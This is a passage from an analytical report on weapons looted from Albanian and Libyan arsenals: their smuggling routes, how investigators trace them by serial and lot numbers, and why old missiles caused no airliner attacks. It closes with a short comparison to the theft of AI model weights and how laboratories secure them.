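In January 2001 another ethnic Albanian force, the National Liberation Army, began an insurgency in northern Macedonia. It could get Albanian weapons in several ways. Some had entered Macedonia soon after the looting. During the Kosovo war, smugglers moved more through the country and hid some of them there. Observers reported that when NATO disarmed the KLA, many arms went to Macedonia or back into northern Albania.

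A rifle from an Albanian depot could have gone to Kosovo in 1998 and then to Macedonia two years later. Adding separate estimates for Kosovo and Macedonia would count it twice.

The rebels' former chief of staff, Gezim Ostreni, laughed off IWPR's questions about how they had armed themselves, calling the details a military secret. Under the peace agreement of August 2001, the rebels promised NATO 3,000 weapons and handed over about 3,800. Ostreni said these were all they had, but some observers believed the rebels had far more.

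The number of illegal weapons in Macedonia as a whole was even less certain. A local estimate was 80,000 to 100,000, while an official one was 700,000, or about one for every three inhabitants. Many of these weapons did not come from Albania. In 2001 the Macedonian government armed reservists and village units, and a senior police officer told IWPR that guns often left the warehouses with no record.

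By late 2003 the trade had slowed. General Zehedin Tushi, the Macedonian army's deputy chief of staff, thought much of the smuggling had stopped because the market was saturated. The little that still came in mostly passed through ordinary road crossings.

### Criminals in Italy, Greece and Albania

Rebels bought rifles in bulk, but criminals need only a few at a time and keep buying after a war ends. Global Initiative reported in 2021 that Albanian Kalashnikovs, especially the Chinese-made ones, were in high demand among the Italian mafia and groups in Greece, Montenegro and Kosovo. Its source, a 2015 threat assessment, does not give the number of guns. *Shadow Routes* (Kanellopoulos, 2025) also describes Albania as a significant source of illegal firearms for European markets and a transit point for others. It attributes this to leftover weapons, easily crossed borders and corruption.

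Albanian prosecutors see less of this trade than these accounts might suggest. Ritvan Suka, head of the trafficking and serious violent crime section at the Tirana prosecution office, said in early 2026 that officers sometimes caught weapons at the port or airport on their way to Italy and other EU countries, but that such cases were relatively rare. Prosecutors do not see shipments that go undetected, so his experience cannot show that the flow is small, but it is some reason to doubt that large numbers of guns still cross the Adriatic from Albania.

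Many of the looted weapons caused harm within Albania. On 1 April 2021 Albanian police announced that they had found 18 places in Tirana where a group stored and modified military weapons. They seized sniper rifles, anti-tank weapons, Kalashnikovs, silenced pistols, explosives and two armoured cars. According to the police, the group was selling the arsenal and had supplied some of the weapons for recent contract killings. The police arrested five people, and two others escaped. Nine days later the police found another cache in the city.

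Global Initiative says most of the weapons in these arsenals dated back to the looting, while some were new and recently smuggled in. It cites no serial numbers or depot records, so it may have linked the older weapons to the looting mainly by their age and type. That would be reasonable evidence for an old Chinese rifle in Tirana, though weaker than matching its serial number to depot records.

According to the same report, guns from the old arsenals were used in the vast majority of Albania's organised-crime killings since 1997. The only source for this is one interview with an investigative journalist, and there are no official statistics to check it against. The claim is plausible for Kalashnikovs. On 6 April 2021 gunmen in Shkodra fired around 100 rounds from two Kalashnikov-type rifles to kill a known criminal, Bardhok Pllanaj. But killers also used pistols with silencers, which were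 less likely to have come from the depots, and criminal groups preferred explosives from Montenegro to the old Albanian ones.

### Old Kalashnikovs and new pistols in 2026

By 2026 Albania was importing illegal guns as well as exporting them. The best account of this market is a report by BIRN, a network of investigative journalists in the Balkans, which Alfapress republished. It describes two cases from the same week in March. In one, Tirana police arrested two young men with six SIG Sauer pistols from Montenegro. The pistols are a modern model that sells for €1,500 to €3,000 on the black market. In the other, police chased a 46-year-old man through villages near Tirana and caught him with two Kalashnikovs, TNT and 1,500 rounds of ammunition.

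Over three months, police and prosecutors in Tirana carried out eight operations against traffickers, arrested 16 people and seized 38 weapons. Nearly half of the weapons, mostly Glock and SIG Sauer pistols, came from Kosovo and Montenegro. Two years earlier, there were only 14 trafficking cases all year. Suka attributed the increase to better investigation rather than more smuggling, which is plausible because his office had begun using special investigative methods.

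He also said that people import guns into Albania, despite the many already there, because the weapons of 1997 are old and wealthy criminal groups want modern ones. Some buyers also want a "clean" gun that the police cannot link to an earlier crime. Even so, criminals used the Kalashnikov most, because it was easy to get from the old stocks. Old rifles, ammunition and explosives also continued to leave Albania for neighbouring countries.

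Police reports from the following months show both kinds of goods. SEESAC describes three cases from April. On 9 April police stopped a 25-year-old man driving a Kalashnikov to a buyer. Two days later they found five automatic rifles, three pistols and about 900 cartridges at a house in Tirana, and suspected a former member of the armed forces of keeping them there to sell to criminal groups. On 24 April they caught a man who, investigators said, was asking €1,500 each for two pistols and €8,000 for a military-grade firearm whose model SEESAC does not name. In August police in Maminas, west of the capital, arrested a man from Kukes with three pistols that they believed he had brought from Kosovo for criminal groups, according to *Trafikonte armë zjarri nga Kosova me qëllim shitjen e tyre në grupet* (2026).

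In 1998 guns moved from Albania to Kosovo. A generation later, the more valuable ones were moving from Kosovo to Albania. The change means that buyers with money had stopped wanting the looted weapons, not that the weapons had run out.

### How investigators trace a Libyan weapon

Libya's weapons are easier to trace than Albania's because foreign investigators took an early interest in them and could examine weapons still in Libya for comparison. Conflict Armament Research's *Investigating Cross-border Weapon Transfers in the Sahel* (2016) gives the clearest description of the tracing method. The organisation sends teams to photograph seized weapons and record their markings. It does not rely on pictures from social media, which rarely show enough detail and whose origin is hard to verify.

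The simplest way to trace a weapon is to ask the country that made it who bought it. This often fails for Libyan weapons, because export records from the 1970s may be missing and some governments do not answer. Investigators then compare the weapon with others whose location they know. A lot number identifies a production batch, and a serial number identifies one item. If a rifle in Mali and a rifle in Libya have close serial numbers, they may have left the factory in the same consignment.

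There was no full inventory of Qaddafi's arsenal to compare with, so in July and August 2015 the organisation's investigators visited Tripoli, Misrata and the southern city of Sebha to build a partial one. Their largest sample belonged to a Misrata militia that had seized weapons from smugglers and local fighters around Sebha.

Three Polish assault rifles of the same model, all from a 1976 batch with the prefix HT, show what the method can and cannot prove.

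| Where investigators recorded the rifle | Who had it | Serial number |
|---|---|---|
| Sirte, Libya | Islamic State fighters | HT 13907 |
| Kidal, northern Mali | an unidentified armed group | HT 16389 |
| Obo, Central African Republic | fighters from one of two militias | HT 19508 |

The numbers are about 2,500 and 3,100 apart, close enough for the rifles to have come from a single large order. Poland confirmed that in the late 1970s it had exported rifles of this model with Arabic sight markings to Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Yemen. It had sold none to Mali or the Central African Republic. Libya is therefore the most likely origin, but the Polish factory could have split the batch between customers, and the fighters in Sirte could have brought their rifle from abroad. The link to Obo is the weakest because Conflict Armament Research lists that rifle's sight markings as unknown.

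Knowing which stocks were looted makes a match more convincing. Suppose a factory sent 800 missiles from one lot to Libya and 200 to another country. If a tenth of the missiles in Libya leaked and only a hundredth of the others did, 82 would be loose, 80 of them from Libya. A missile from this lot found on the black market would have a 98 per cent chance of having come from Libya, although Libya received only 80 per cent of the lot.

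Even a certain match to Libyan stock does not show when a weapon left Libya. Qaddafi armed governments and rebel groups in Africa and the Middle East for decades, so a rebel's Libyan rifle may have been a gift from the 1980s. The method also misses many weapons from the depots, because investigators have seen only a small part of the Libyan stock. The number of matches is therefore a minimum for the weapons that left Libya at any time, and a less reliable guide to the number looted in 2011.

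### Libya's missiles abroad

The UN Panel of Experts used this method on shoulder-fired missiles. Small Arms Survey lists the cases from 2011 to 2014 in which the Panel linked launch tubes or missiles to Libya.

| Country | Tubes or missiles | Evidence of Libyan origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 10 | Lebanese authorities found them on a ship that had loaded in Misrata |
| Mali | 13 | the French government traced at least two to Libya |
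| Tunisia | 8 | one tube's lot number also appeared in Libya, with very close serial numbers |
| Central African Republic | 1 | its lot number also appeared in Libya, with fairly close serial numbers |
| Total | 32 | |

In April 2012, Lebanese authorities stopped the ship *Letfallah II* near Tripoli, Lebanon. Its weapons were reportedly bound for rebels in Syria. This is the best-documented case because investigators knew both the weapons' markings and the port where they were loaded.

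Of the 32 items, 14 have a direct link to Libya. Two of the Malian missiles, one of the Tunisian ones and the Central African tube were traced individually, and the ship's route links the ten in Lebanon. The other 18 probably came from Libya too, since the authorities in Mali and Tunisia found them with or near traced ones. The Central African tube may have left Libya before the war.

Conflict Armament Research also found that a missile from the Lebanese seizure, one that international forces captured in northern Mali and one from Sebha all had the same lot number. Different smuggling routes may therefore have started at the same Libyan depot. If so, guarding that depot in 2011 could have kept missiles off routes to two continents.

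By early 2015 there were reports of smuggled Libyan missiles in Algeria, Chad, Egypt, Gaza, Lebanon, Mali, Niger, Syria and Tunisia. The Panel had confirmed missiles in only three of these places, and also in the Central African Republic. Some of the unconfirmed claims were much larger than the confirmed cases. Algeria said it had found 100 "antiaircraft missiles" in a single cache in 2013 and at least ten more the following year, but the Small Arms Survey could find no photographs of them. Officials in Chad reported seizing several dozen but had not let the Panel examine them. An unnamed government told the Panel that Libyan missiles had reached Syria in 2013, but there was no public evidence of this.

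The evidence from Niger is more convincing. In October 2014 French and Nigerien troops stopped a convoy linked to al-Qaeda in the north of the country, reportedly traveling from Libya to Mali, and seized several missiles of the type Qaddafi had owned. Two months later French and Malian troops dug up three more near the Malian town of Almoustarat. The manufacturing dates on two of them were consistent with Libya's purchases, but too few Libyan serial numbers were public to confirm a match.

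People readily blamed Libya for missiles found in Egypt. In September 2011, Egyptian media described missiles seized near Ismailia as American weapons smuggled from Libya. The photographs showed the Igla-1, a Soviet-designed model that the United States does not make and Qaddafi is not known to have bought. In 2013, Egyptian authorities recovered missiles of a type Libya had held, but their photographs do not show the markings that could help trace them.

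The 32 confirmed items equal about 1 per cent of 3,000 missiles, the low end of the British estimate of how many were still unaccounted for in 2013. More may have leaked, because border guards catch only some smugglers and governments do not always let experts see what was seized. But militias had good reasons to keep their missiles, so most of the missing ones may never have left Libya.

### Rifles, rockets and ammunition in the Sahel

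Rifles and ammunition attracted less attention than missiles but left Libya in much larger quantities. According to Hassane Koné's analysis in allAfrica, smugglers took them through the Salvador Pass in the far north of Niger and through the Tibesti region of Chad. The same drivers and middlemen also carried fuel, drugs, gold and migrants, so they already had vehicles and buyers and knew the desert well.

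Mali is the best-documented destination. Besides the Polish rifle in Kidal, Conflict Armament Research matched Belgian and French 60 mm and 81 mm mortar rounds to others found in Sebha. Unidentified insurgents had been firing the rounds at UN bases in northern Mali since mid-2014. Investigators also matched North Korean rockets in the Central African Republic and Lebanon by lot number, and found rockets with nearly consecutive serial numbers in Tripoli and north-eastern Syria. Some of the Libyan weapons that reached Syrian rebels later passed to Islamic State.

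The organisation concluded that armed groups in Chad and Niger had obtained small arms and shoulder-fired missiles from Qaddafi's stocks. Koné adds that several Chadian and Tuareg rebel movements have used southern Libya as a rear base where they could buy weapons and ammunition. Groups based there do not need smugglers to bring them weapons, so border seizures understate what they obtained.

Officials often name Nigeria in their warnings, but the public evidence is thinner. In June 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told delegates in New York that weapons looted in Libya in 2011 had resurfaced among extremist groups in Nigeria and the wider Sahel, according to allAfrica's *Libyan Weapons Fueling Extremist Groups in Nigeria and Sahel* (2026). allAfrica's *Des déserts libyens aux armes imprimées en 3D* (2026), which covers the same meeting, also mentions Niger and Burkina Faso.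 A photograph in Alwasat's *تحذير أممي من «الأسلحة الشبحية» في ليبيا* shows seized weapons displayed by Nigerian authorities, who say smugglers brought them from Libya through neighbouring countries.

None of these statements includes a lot or serial number. Koné also thinks Libyan weapons strengthened Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and the smuggling routes make this likely. But Nigeria's insurgents also seize weapons closer to home. After attacking the town of Wulgo, the local Islamic State branch released photographs of the drones, machine guns and ammunition it had seized there, according to ADF Magazine (2025), which the US military's Africa Command publishes.

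### Libyan weapons and the Mali war of 2012

In early 2012 Tuareg rebels attacked the army in northern Mali. Islamist groups fought alongside them and soon took over much of the territory. Conflict Armament Research states that weapons from Qaddafi's stocks "fuelled" both insurgencies, and Koné writes that the weapons contributed to the outbreak of the crisis, but neither calls them its sole cause.

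The timing of the rebellion suggests a strong Libyan influence. Qaddafi had recruited large numbers of Tuareg into his army, including into the Islamic Legion and the Maghawir Brigade. Many of them left for Mali and Niger in 2011, and the rebellion began within months. They had military training and knew the depots around Sebha and Ubari, where the regime had kept large stocks. Because weapons and trained men arrived in northern Mali together, their effects are hard to separate.

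Looted weapons are also only a partial explanation for Mali's 2012 rebellion. Tuareg rebels had fought the Malian state in the 1990s, when Qaddafi still controlled his depots, so they could start a war without looted Libyan arms. Niger also received returning Tuareg fighters and Libyan weapons but had no comparable rebellion in 2012. Conditions in Mali must have mattered too, whether the strength of its army, its politics or its relations with the Tuareg.

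The physical evidence cannot settle the question either. Investigators recorded most of the matched weapons in Mali between 2012 and 2015, after the war had started. By then the fighters could also have captured weapons from the Malian army, which abandoned depots as it retreated. In March 2015 investigators photographed empty Grad rocket crates in an abandoned army store south of Gao. Two months earlier, somebody had used the same model of rocket in an improvised attack near Ansongo, further down the Niger.

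Libya's collapse probably made the 2012 rebellion in Mali earlier and more powerful. Without the looted weapons there might still have been a revolt, but returning soldiers with only hunting guns and old rifles would have found it harder to drive the army out of half the country. Once they had driven it out, Mali's own depots also became a source of weapons.

### Whether Libya's share has fallen

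Conflict Armament Research concluded in 2016 that illegal weapons in the Sahel since 2011 had not come mainly from Libya. Its investigators were surprised by how many came from Côte d'Ivoire. They also found that the flow out of Libya had fallen somewhat since 2014. Armed groups and security officials attributed this partly to better patrols in Chad and along the borders of Niger and Algeria. The new civil war in Libya also raised demand there, so smugglers could sell weapons without taking them across the desert.

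Jihadists then stepped up attacks on army barracks in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger to loot their weapons, according to Koné, quoted in ADF Magazine (2022). Libya's war therefore probably reduced smuggling to the Sahel but gave armed groups another reason to attack the region's armies.

Later figures fit this account. Conflict Armament Research's *Point-Blank* covers weapons that forces in the central Sahel recovered from jihadist groups between 2015 and 2023. The sample held more than 700 weapons, according to ReliefWeb, and investigators identified at least a fifth of them, or at least 140, as coming from the stocks of Burkina Faso, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia, Libya, Mali, Niger and Nigeria. Libya supplied only part of that fifth.

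Libya's share may have been larger than this, because investigators could not identify the source of most of the other weapons. There is no comparable percentage for 2012, when the share was presumably at its highest. The evidence for a decline comes more from accounts by smugglers, officials and fighters than from a series of counts.

A GPS Daily summary of research by the UN's drugs and crime office similarly describes Libya as a once-important source, but says that most trafficked weapons in the region now come from national armies, through battlefield capture, theft or corrupt soldiers. Smugglers usually move them in small shipments, a method the UN calls "ant-trafficking". Global Initiative's *Arms trafficking routes into northern Mali have been disrupted* adds that a route from northern Nigeria through Niger is becoming important, especially for the Islamic State group in the Sahel.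 Some weapons on that route may be moving out of Nigeria, which UN officials mention as a destination for Libyan arms.

The claim that newer guns have replaced Qaddafi's old ones is less accurate. They seemed to be doing so in 2015 and 2016, when jihadists who attacked hotels and security forces in Mali, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire used Iraqi rifles and Chinese rifles made in 2011. The Chinese rifles' serial numbers fell among those of rifles that Kurdish fighters had captured from Islamic State in Syria, and Conflict Armament Research thought this might indicate a link to suppliers in the Middle East. Its later, larger study found that jihadist groups had no weapon sources of their own and relied on the same local theft and capture as other armed groups. Most of the guns were Cold War models, including Chinese rifles from the 1960s.

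The change is clearer in ammunition. Conflict Armament Research's *Stray Bullets*, which covers cartridges recovered from the same groups, found that a growing proportion had been made within ten years of being diverted. A significant share had most likely come from the region's own armies. Because a rifle can outlast several owners while spent cartridges must be replaced, old Libyan rifles can remain in use with new ammunition from elsewhere.

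### Libya as a route for newer weapons

Weapons still leave Libya, but many no longer come from the arsenals looted in 2011. As early as 2015, investigators in southern Libya found Russian, Chinese and Sudanese ammunition made after the UN imposed its arms embargo. Some of the Sudanese rounds may have reached Mali by that January. According to Inkstick, weapons seized in central Niger in February 2022 had been made in European and Asian factories within the previous five years and had allegedly passed through Libya.

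The UN Panel's latest report covers October 2024 to February 2026. The Panel found continuous breaches of the embargo and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among the states responsible, according to *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026). Each new delivery makes tracing harder, because a weapon smuggled out of Libya may have arrived only a year or two earlier.

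According to The New Arab, the Panel found that a battalion of Haftar's army in the southern town of Kufra had helped send weapons, fuel and recruits, including Colombian mercenaries, to the Rapid Support Forces. These paramilitaries have been fighting Sudan's army since 2023. Koné warns that the same supply line could serve other buyers. In May 2026 Mali's Tuareg rebels were also running supplies through southern Libya and Niger, according to Africa Intelligence's *Azawad Liberation Front uses south Libya as back-up base for operations* (2026), although the supplies may not all be weapons.

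### How long each leak has lasted

Both countries had a few years of heavy smuggling followed by a long period in which the weapons continued to circulate in smaller numbers.

| | Albania | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Looting | March 1997 | 2011 |
| Heaviest known outflow | 1998 to 2001 | 2011 to about 2014 |
| Signs of decline | by late 2003 | from 2014 |
| Recent evidence | prosecutors describe exports of old Kalashnikovs in early 2026 | UN officials report looted weapons in the Sahel in June 2026 |
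| Years since the looting | 29 | 15 |

The dates of the heaviest outflow are approximate because they depend on when wars drew attention to the weapons. Smuggling also started sooner in Libya than in Albania. The first unconfirmed reports of missiles crossing the Libyan border date from April 2011, two months into the war. Albania's largest known flow came after fighting broke out in Kosovo, a year after the looting.

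In both cases, demand seems to explain the timing of smuggling better than the number of loose weapons does. Albanians had just as many guns at home in late 1997 as in early 1998, but the war in Kosovo then created a foreign market for them. Exports fell once Kosovo and Macedonia had plenty of guns and were at peace. In Libya, the fighting of 2014 kept weapons in the country because Libyans wanted them.

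Another surge in smuggling is more likely from Libya than from Albania. Albania's remaining looted weapons are old and scattered among many owners, and its wealthier criminals are already importing better ones. Libyan militias still hold large stocks in a few places, and they could sell the surplus if a political settlement disbanded them.

Smuggling from Albania and Libya is unlikely to end soon on its own. Rifles, machine guns and grenade launchers can work for decades, and UN officials stress that they stay dangerous as long as their owners can get ammunition. In the Sahel, much of that ammunition now seems to come from the region's own armies. Guarding those armies' ammunition would probably limit the harm from Qaddafi's old rifles more than trying to find the rifles would.

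## Ageing, missing parts and the attacks that did not happen

A year after Qaddafi fell, Roach and Zuckerman (2012) warned in *MANPADS on the Loose* that about 10,000 of his shoulder-fired missiles were still missing and that such weapons could bring down a commercial jet. There is no documented case of a looted Libyan missile hitting an airliner. The missiles were old, many lacked parts and the model had a poor record, but this does not fully explain why nobody seems even to have tried. The choices of the people who held the missiles probably mattered at least as much.

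### The record from 2011 to 2026

Rebels fired few missiles during the 2011 war, partly because a no-fly zone soon grounded most of Qaddafi's aircraft. By June 2015 the Small Arms Survey had found no documented missile attack on a commercial airliner in North Africa and only a handful on military aircraft, all in Libya and Egypt. The only confirmed success was in January 2014, when militants in Sinai shot down an Egyptian military helicopter and killed five soldiers. The militants had altered their video of the attack, but the visible parts of the weapon suggested a newer Soviet-designed model that Qaddafi is not known to have owned. The UN Panel of Experts told the UN Security Council (2014) that it knew of no missile attacks in the Sahel since the Libyan uprising.

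In *Persistent Perils*, Schroeder (2024) counted 237 reports of armed groups illicitly holding, passing on or using shoulder-fired missiles in the Middle East and North Africa between 2015 and August 2023. He describes several launches at military aircraft, including one that appears to have brought down a Turkish helicopter in 2016, but none at an airliner. Although he was tracking missiles rather than attacks, he would very likely have included an attack on an airliner.

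The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had even more reason to mention an attack on an airliner, because it was justifying a flight ban. Its *Extension of the Prohibition Against Certain Flights in the Territory and Airspace* (2025) bars American airlines from Libyan airspace until March 2028, partly because both sides in Libya had used anti-aircraft missiles, possibly including shoulder-fired ones, since the 2020 ceasefire. It named no attack on an airliner. The FAA thought extremists probably still wanted to hit civil aircraft, but called the danger to low-flying planes "somewhat diminished". Much of its concern was about mistakes, because armed groups with missiles may not know which aircraft are civilian. In August 2022 Haftar's forces claimed to have shot down an American drone, although its operator had coordinated the flight with Libyan authorities.

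Other regulators have since become less cautious. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, lifted its longstanding restrictions on Libyan airspace in the autumn of 2026, according to officials cited in ch-aviation's *Libya, Syria shed decade-long airspace restrictions*. On 1 December a military transport plane crashed at an airport in eastern Libya, but this seems to have been an accident. Two military sources told Reuters that the plane had left the runway in bad weather, according to the Greek news site Onalert.

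### Missiles past their shelf life

The Strela-2M, which made up nearly all of Libya's stock, has an estimated shelf life of 10 to 20 years. Even Libya's newest missiles were about 25 years old when looters reached the depots, and about 40 by 2026.

However, shelf life is only how long a manufacturer expects a stored weapon to keep its quality, and many weapons work for much longer. Schroeder, who also wrote the Small Arms Survey's 2015 study, later asked munitions experts about this and concluded that common assumptions about old missiles were often wrong. His two studies describe five examinations of missiles or their parts.

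| What was examined | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Libyan missiles | 2013 | some still serviceable |
| 499 launch tubes in Libya | 2012–13 | about a quarter beyond use or only fragments |
| Peruvian military missiles made in 1971 | 2019 | fully functional |
| About three dozen missiles of several models in South Asia | 2006 | no visible decay, and none noticeable on X-rays |
| 50 missiles that Syrian rebels took from an army base | 2012 | none worked, according to the rebels |

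The Peruvian missiles had received no maintenance in 48 years, but nobody had looted them or driven them across a desert. The Syrian missiles came from a war, and the only evidence about them is what the rebels told a journalist. The rebels may have blamed the missiles for some of their own mistakes.

Libya's missiles probably varied as much as these examples. An American contractor wrote in 2011 that many of those recovered "still appeared to be in excellent condition", but that describes only their appearance. Photographs show other Libyan missiles caked with dirt or badly corroded. The 2013 tests are the most useful evidence, because the parts had reportedly turned up outside Libya and so had probably been handled roughly. But the UN Panel did not report how many parts the experts tested, so "some" could mean most of them or very few.

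Armed groups have also launched decades-old missiles of this type in Gaza, Iraq, Libya and Syria in recent years. These launches show that age had not ruined all of the missiles, though one that launches may still be unable to hit anything. Age must have reduced the number of working missiles in Libya, perhaps by a lot, but probably not to zero.

### Damage and missing gripstocks

The 499 tubes show that physical damage was common, but they are not a fair sample of the looted missiles. NATO bombs had wrecked many of the damaged ones inside their depots. Missiles that looters had already carried away escaped the bombing, but they spent years in pick-up trucks and improvised stores. Some missiles may never have worked. A Libyan official told a bomb-disposal technician that a significant number had arrived from the manufacturer with defective parts.

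A missile also needs a gripstock, and few of these seem to have left Libya. The seizures abroad that yielded the 32 confirmed Libyan missiles and tubes included only four gripstocks, two in Tunisia and one each in Lebanon and Mali. In Libya itself, Schroeder has twelve entries for old missiles of this type between 2015 and 2023, and only one clearly shows a complete weapon. The owner of a photographed tube may still have had a gripstock but left it out of the picture or kept it somewhere else. In 2015 a member of a private Facebook group whose members were mostly thought to be in Libya advertised a gripstock for sale, so there may have been some trade in them.

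These shortages made the threat much smaller than the number of missing missiles suggested. If 3,000 missiles were loose, the low end of the British estimate for 2013, and only one in ten still worked, there would have been 300 working missiles. With one gripstock for every eight of those, armed groups could have had about 37 complete weapons at any one time. Although that is a small arsenal for a war, it is a large one for terrorists, who need only one success. Damage and missing parts alone therefore cannot explain the absence of attacks.

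### The old model's poor record

Missiles of the Strela-2 family have often missed. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, guerrillas fired them at Soviet and Afghan government aircraft, and only about 3 per cent hit. In Iraq, looters took thousands of missiles in 2003, but the Brookings Institution counted only 75 American military helicopters lost by 2011. Enemy fire caused about half of these losses, and missiles caused only some of those.

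Attacks on civilian and government planes have also tended to fail. In 2001 the Basque separatist group ETA tried repeatedly to shoot down the Spanish prime minister's plane, but the missile failed to launch. A year later two missiles missed the Israeli airliner carrying 271 people at Mombasa. In 2003 Iraqi militants hit a DHL cargo plane leaving Baghdad. It lost its hydraulics and a wing was badly damaged, but the crew landed it safely.

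The DHL attack also shows why the old missiles still worried governments. The militants fired both an old missile and a newer model at the plane, and only the old one hit. Schroeder notes that the improvements in later missiles matter less against a large airliner with no defences than against a fast military jet. By 2011 shoulder-fired missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft worldwide, and about 28 of them had crashed, killing more than 800 people.

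### Reasons not to fire

Many Libyan commanders had good reasons not to attack airliners or help others do so. They were reluctant to part with their missiles, and the UN Panel suggested as early as 2012 that this reluctance might keep weapons from spreading abroad. The analyst Brian McQuinn told the Small Arms Survey that many commanders feared an attack on the Libyan airlines "which their families regularly use".

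Commanders also had a reason to keep airports open. According to the FAA, armed groups compete for airports such as Tripoli's Mitiga because they can use them for military flights and profitable illegal trade. Shooting down an airliner could close an airport that a militia was making money from.

These motives would not have restrained jihadists from other countries. The UN Panel wrote that the missiles found in Mali and Tunisia in 2013 were clearly part of terrorist groups' arsenals. Those groups had other reasons for caution. An attack on an airliner takes time and money and may expose the people planning it, and most groups lacked the skill to tell which missiles worked. Small Arms Survey (2015) wrote that many of the missiles held by jihadists in Mali might be inoperable. Even newer missiles could be unreliable. A Syrian rebel commander said some of his had malfunctioned and exploded,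 killing or wounding six of his men.

A group that wanted to kill civilians had little reason to choose an old missile over a bomb, which was more dependable. At about the time of the attempt to shoot down the Israeli airliner at Mombasa, a car bomb at a nearby hotel killed or injured more than 50 people.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Poor accuracy can explain why missiles did not hit airliners, but not why there are no documented misses. The two missiles at Mombasa caused no injuries, but governments around the world reacted to them. If groups in North Africa had often fired at airliners and missed, pilots or passengers would probably have reported some launches. Poor accuracy must therefore have mattered mainly by discouraging people from trying.

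Missiles that failed to launch are harder to rule out, because people outside the group may never learn of them. The explanation that the missile meant for the Spanish prime minister's plane had failed came from a former ETA member. Somebody in Libya or Tunisia may have aimed a missile that no longer worked at an airliner, and the attempt may have gone unreported.

In 2019 and 2020, forces on both sides of Libya's civil war were photographed with the FN-6, a much more modern Chinese missile. These forces were not limited to 40-year-old weapons, so their restraint towards airliners must have been largely a choice. The evidence does not show whether they were protecting their families, their airports or their relations with foreign governments.

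The possible explanations for the lack of jihadist missile attacks are almost impossible to separate, because a group would have left the same record whether its missile was broken, it had no gripstock or it preferred bombs. Flight bans kept American airlines out of Libya, but they cannot fully explain the lack of attacks, because a cell in Tunisia still had airliners within reach.

The effect of the American recovery programme is also uncertain. It accounted for about 5,000 items, but thousands of missiles probably remained. Those were enough for an attack, so the programme cannot fully explain why the attacks did not happen. It may have kept missiles from the few people who would have used them, but nobody can identify an attack that it prevented.

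The programme would deserve more credit if Libya had fewer missiles than outsiders thought. The UN mission counted 18,156 missile imports, but Libyan air defence staff told it that Qaddafi had given about 12,000 missiles to other countries. If so, only about 6,000 could have been in Libya in 2011, and the search teams may have dealt with a large share of them. It is unclear whether the mission ever verified the claim.

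A combination of factors most likely explains why the attacks did not happen. Libyan militias held most of the missing missiles and did not want to attack airliners. Jihadists had fewer missiles, could not easily tell which ones worked and had more reliable ways to kill people. Missing parts and the search of the bunkers made it less likely that a willing attacker would get a working weapon. Another attack is still possible, and the newer missiles now in the region are a greater danger than Qaddafi's old ones.

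### Rifles and old explosives

Rifles age much better than missiles, and in 2012 smugglers still thought decades-old ones worth carrying across the Mediterranean. The weapons on the *Letfallah II*, a ship that Lebanon stopped that year, included seven Belgian rifles and four Belgian machine guns. Belgium traced ten of the eleven to sales to Libya under contracts from the 1960s and 1970s, according to the UN Security Council.

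Ammunition can also stay in use for decades. In May 2013 jihadists attacked a military base in Agadez, Niger, and a uranium site elsewhere in the country, killing 24 people. The UN Panel examined 409 rifle cartridges collected from the attackers in Agadez and found 26 types, made between 1954 and 2011. The attackers trusted this mixture enough to use it in a suicide attack, though most of the cartridges probably did not come from Libya.

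A missile's owner cannot test it by firing it, as a rifle's owner can with a few cheap cartridges, because firing uses the missile up. Doubt about its condition therefore makes a missile less useful even if it still works.

As explosives age, they become more dangerous to the people who keep them. A corroded shell may no longer fire properly from a gun but can still explode when someone drops it or tries to take it apart. Some propellants become less stable and can catch fire on their own. Accidents in Albanian homes and at the old Gjegjan base show how long the danger lasts. Waiting for old missiles to fail can make a country somewhat safer, but waiting does little to reduce the danger from rifles and increases the danger from old explosives.

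## What the two cases say about stolen AI model weights

Unlike old rifles, a stolen AI model would not wear out. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between stolen weights and looted arsenals like Albania's and Libya's. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which considers how the US government could respond to a theft of weights, draws on nuclear security instead. It points to a 1946 proposal as a guide for an international AI project.

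The Albanian and Libyan cases are a poor precedent for recovering stolen weights, because a thief takes a copy of the weights and can make more. They are more useful for understanding how custody fails and what limits the damage afterwards.

### How laboratories protect their weights

The standard reference on weight security is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The first level stops amateurs, the third should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders, and the fifth is for a laboratory that a state has made a priority target. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were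 between the second and third levels.

Anthropic, one of those laboratories, aims to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Its standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. It lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The company withheld caveats about six of these controls from the public version of its report and did not say which six.

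According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also recommends that the industry reach RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic's own August account suggests that the company is still some way short of that level.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company made security its first priority in April, ahead of research where necessary, after concluding that its model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

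OpenAI has also tightened its rules. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that work on Astra now requires stronger protection of weights and restricted network access. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can do little to check them. Some other developers have made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

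### Known leaks

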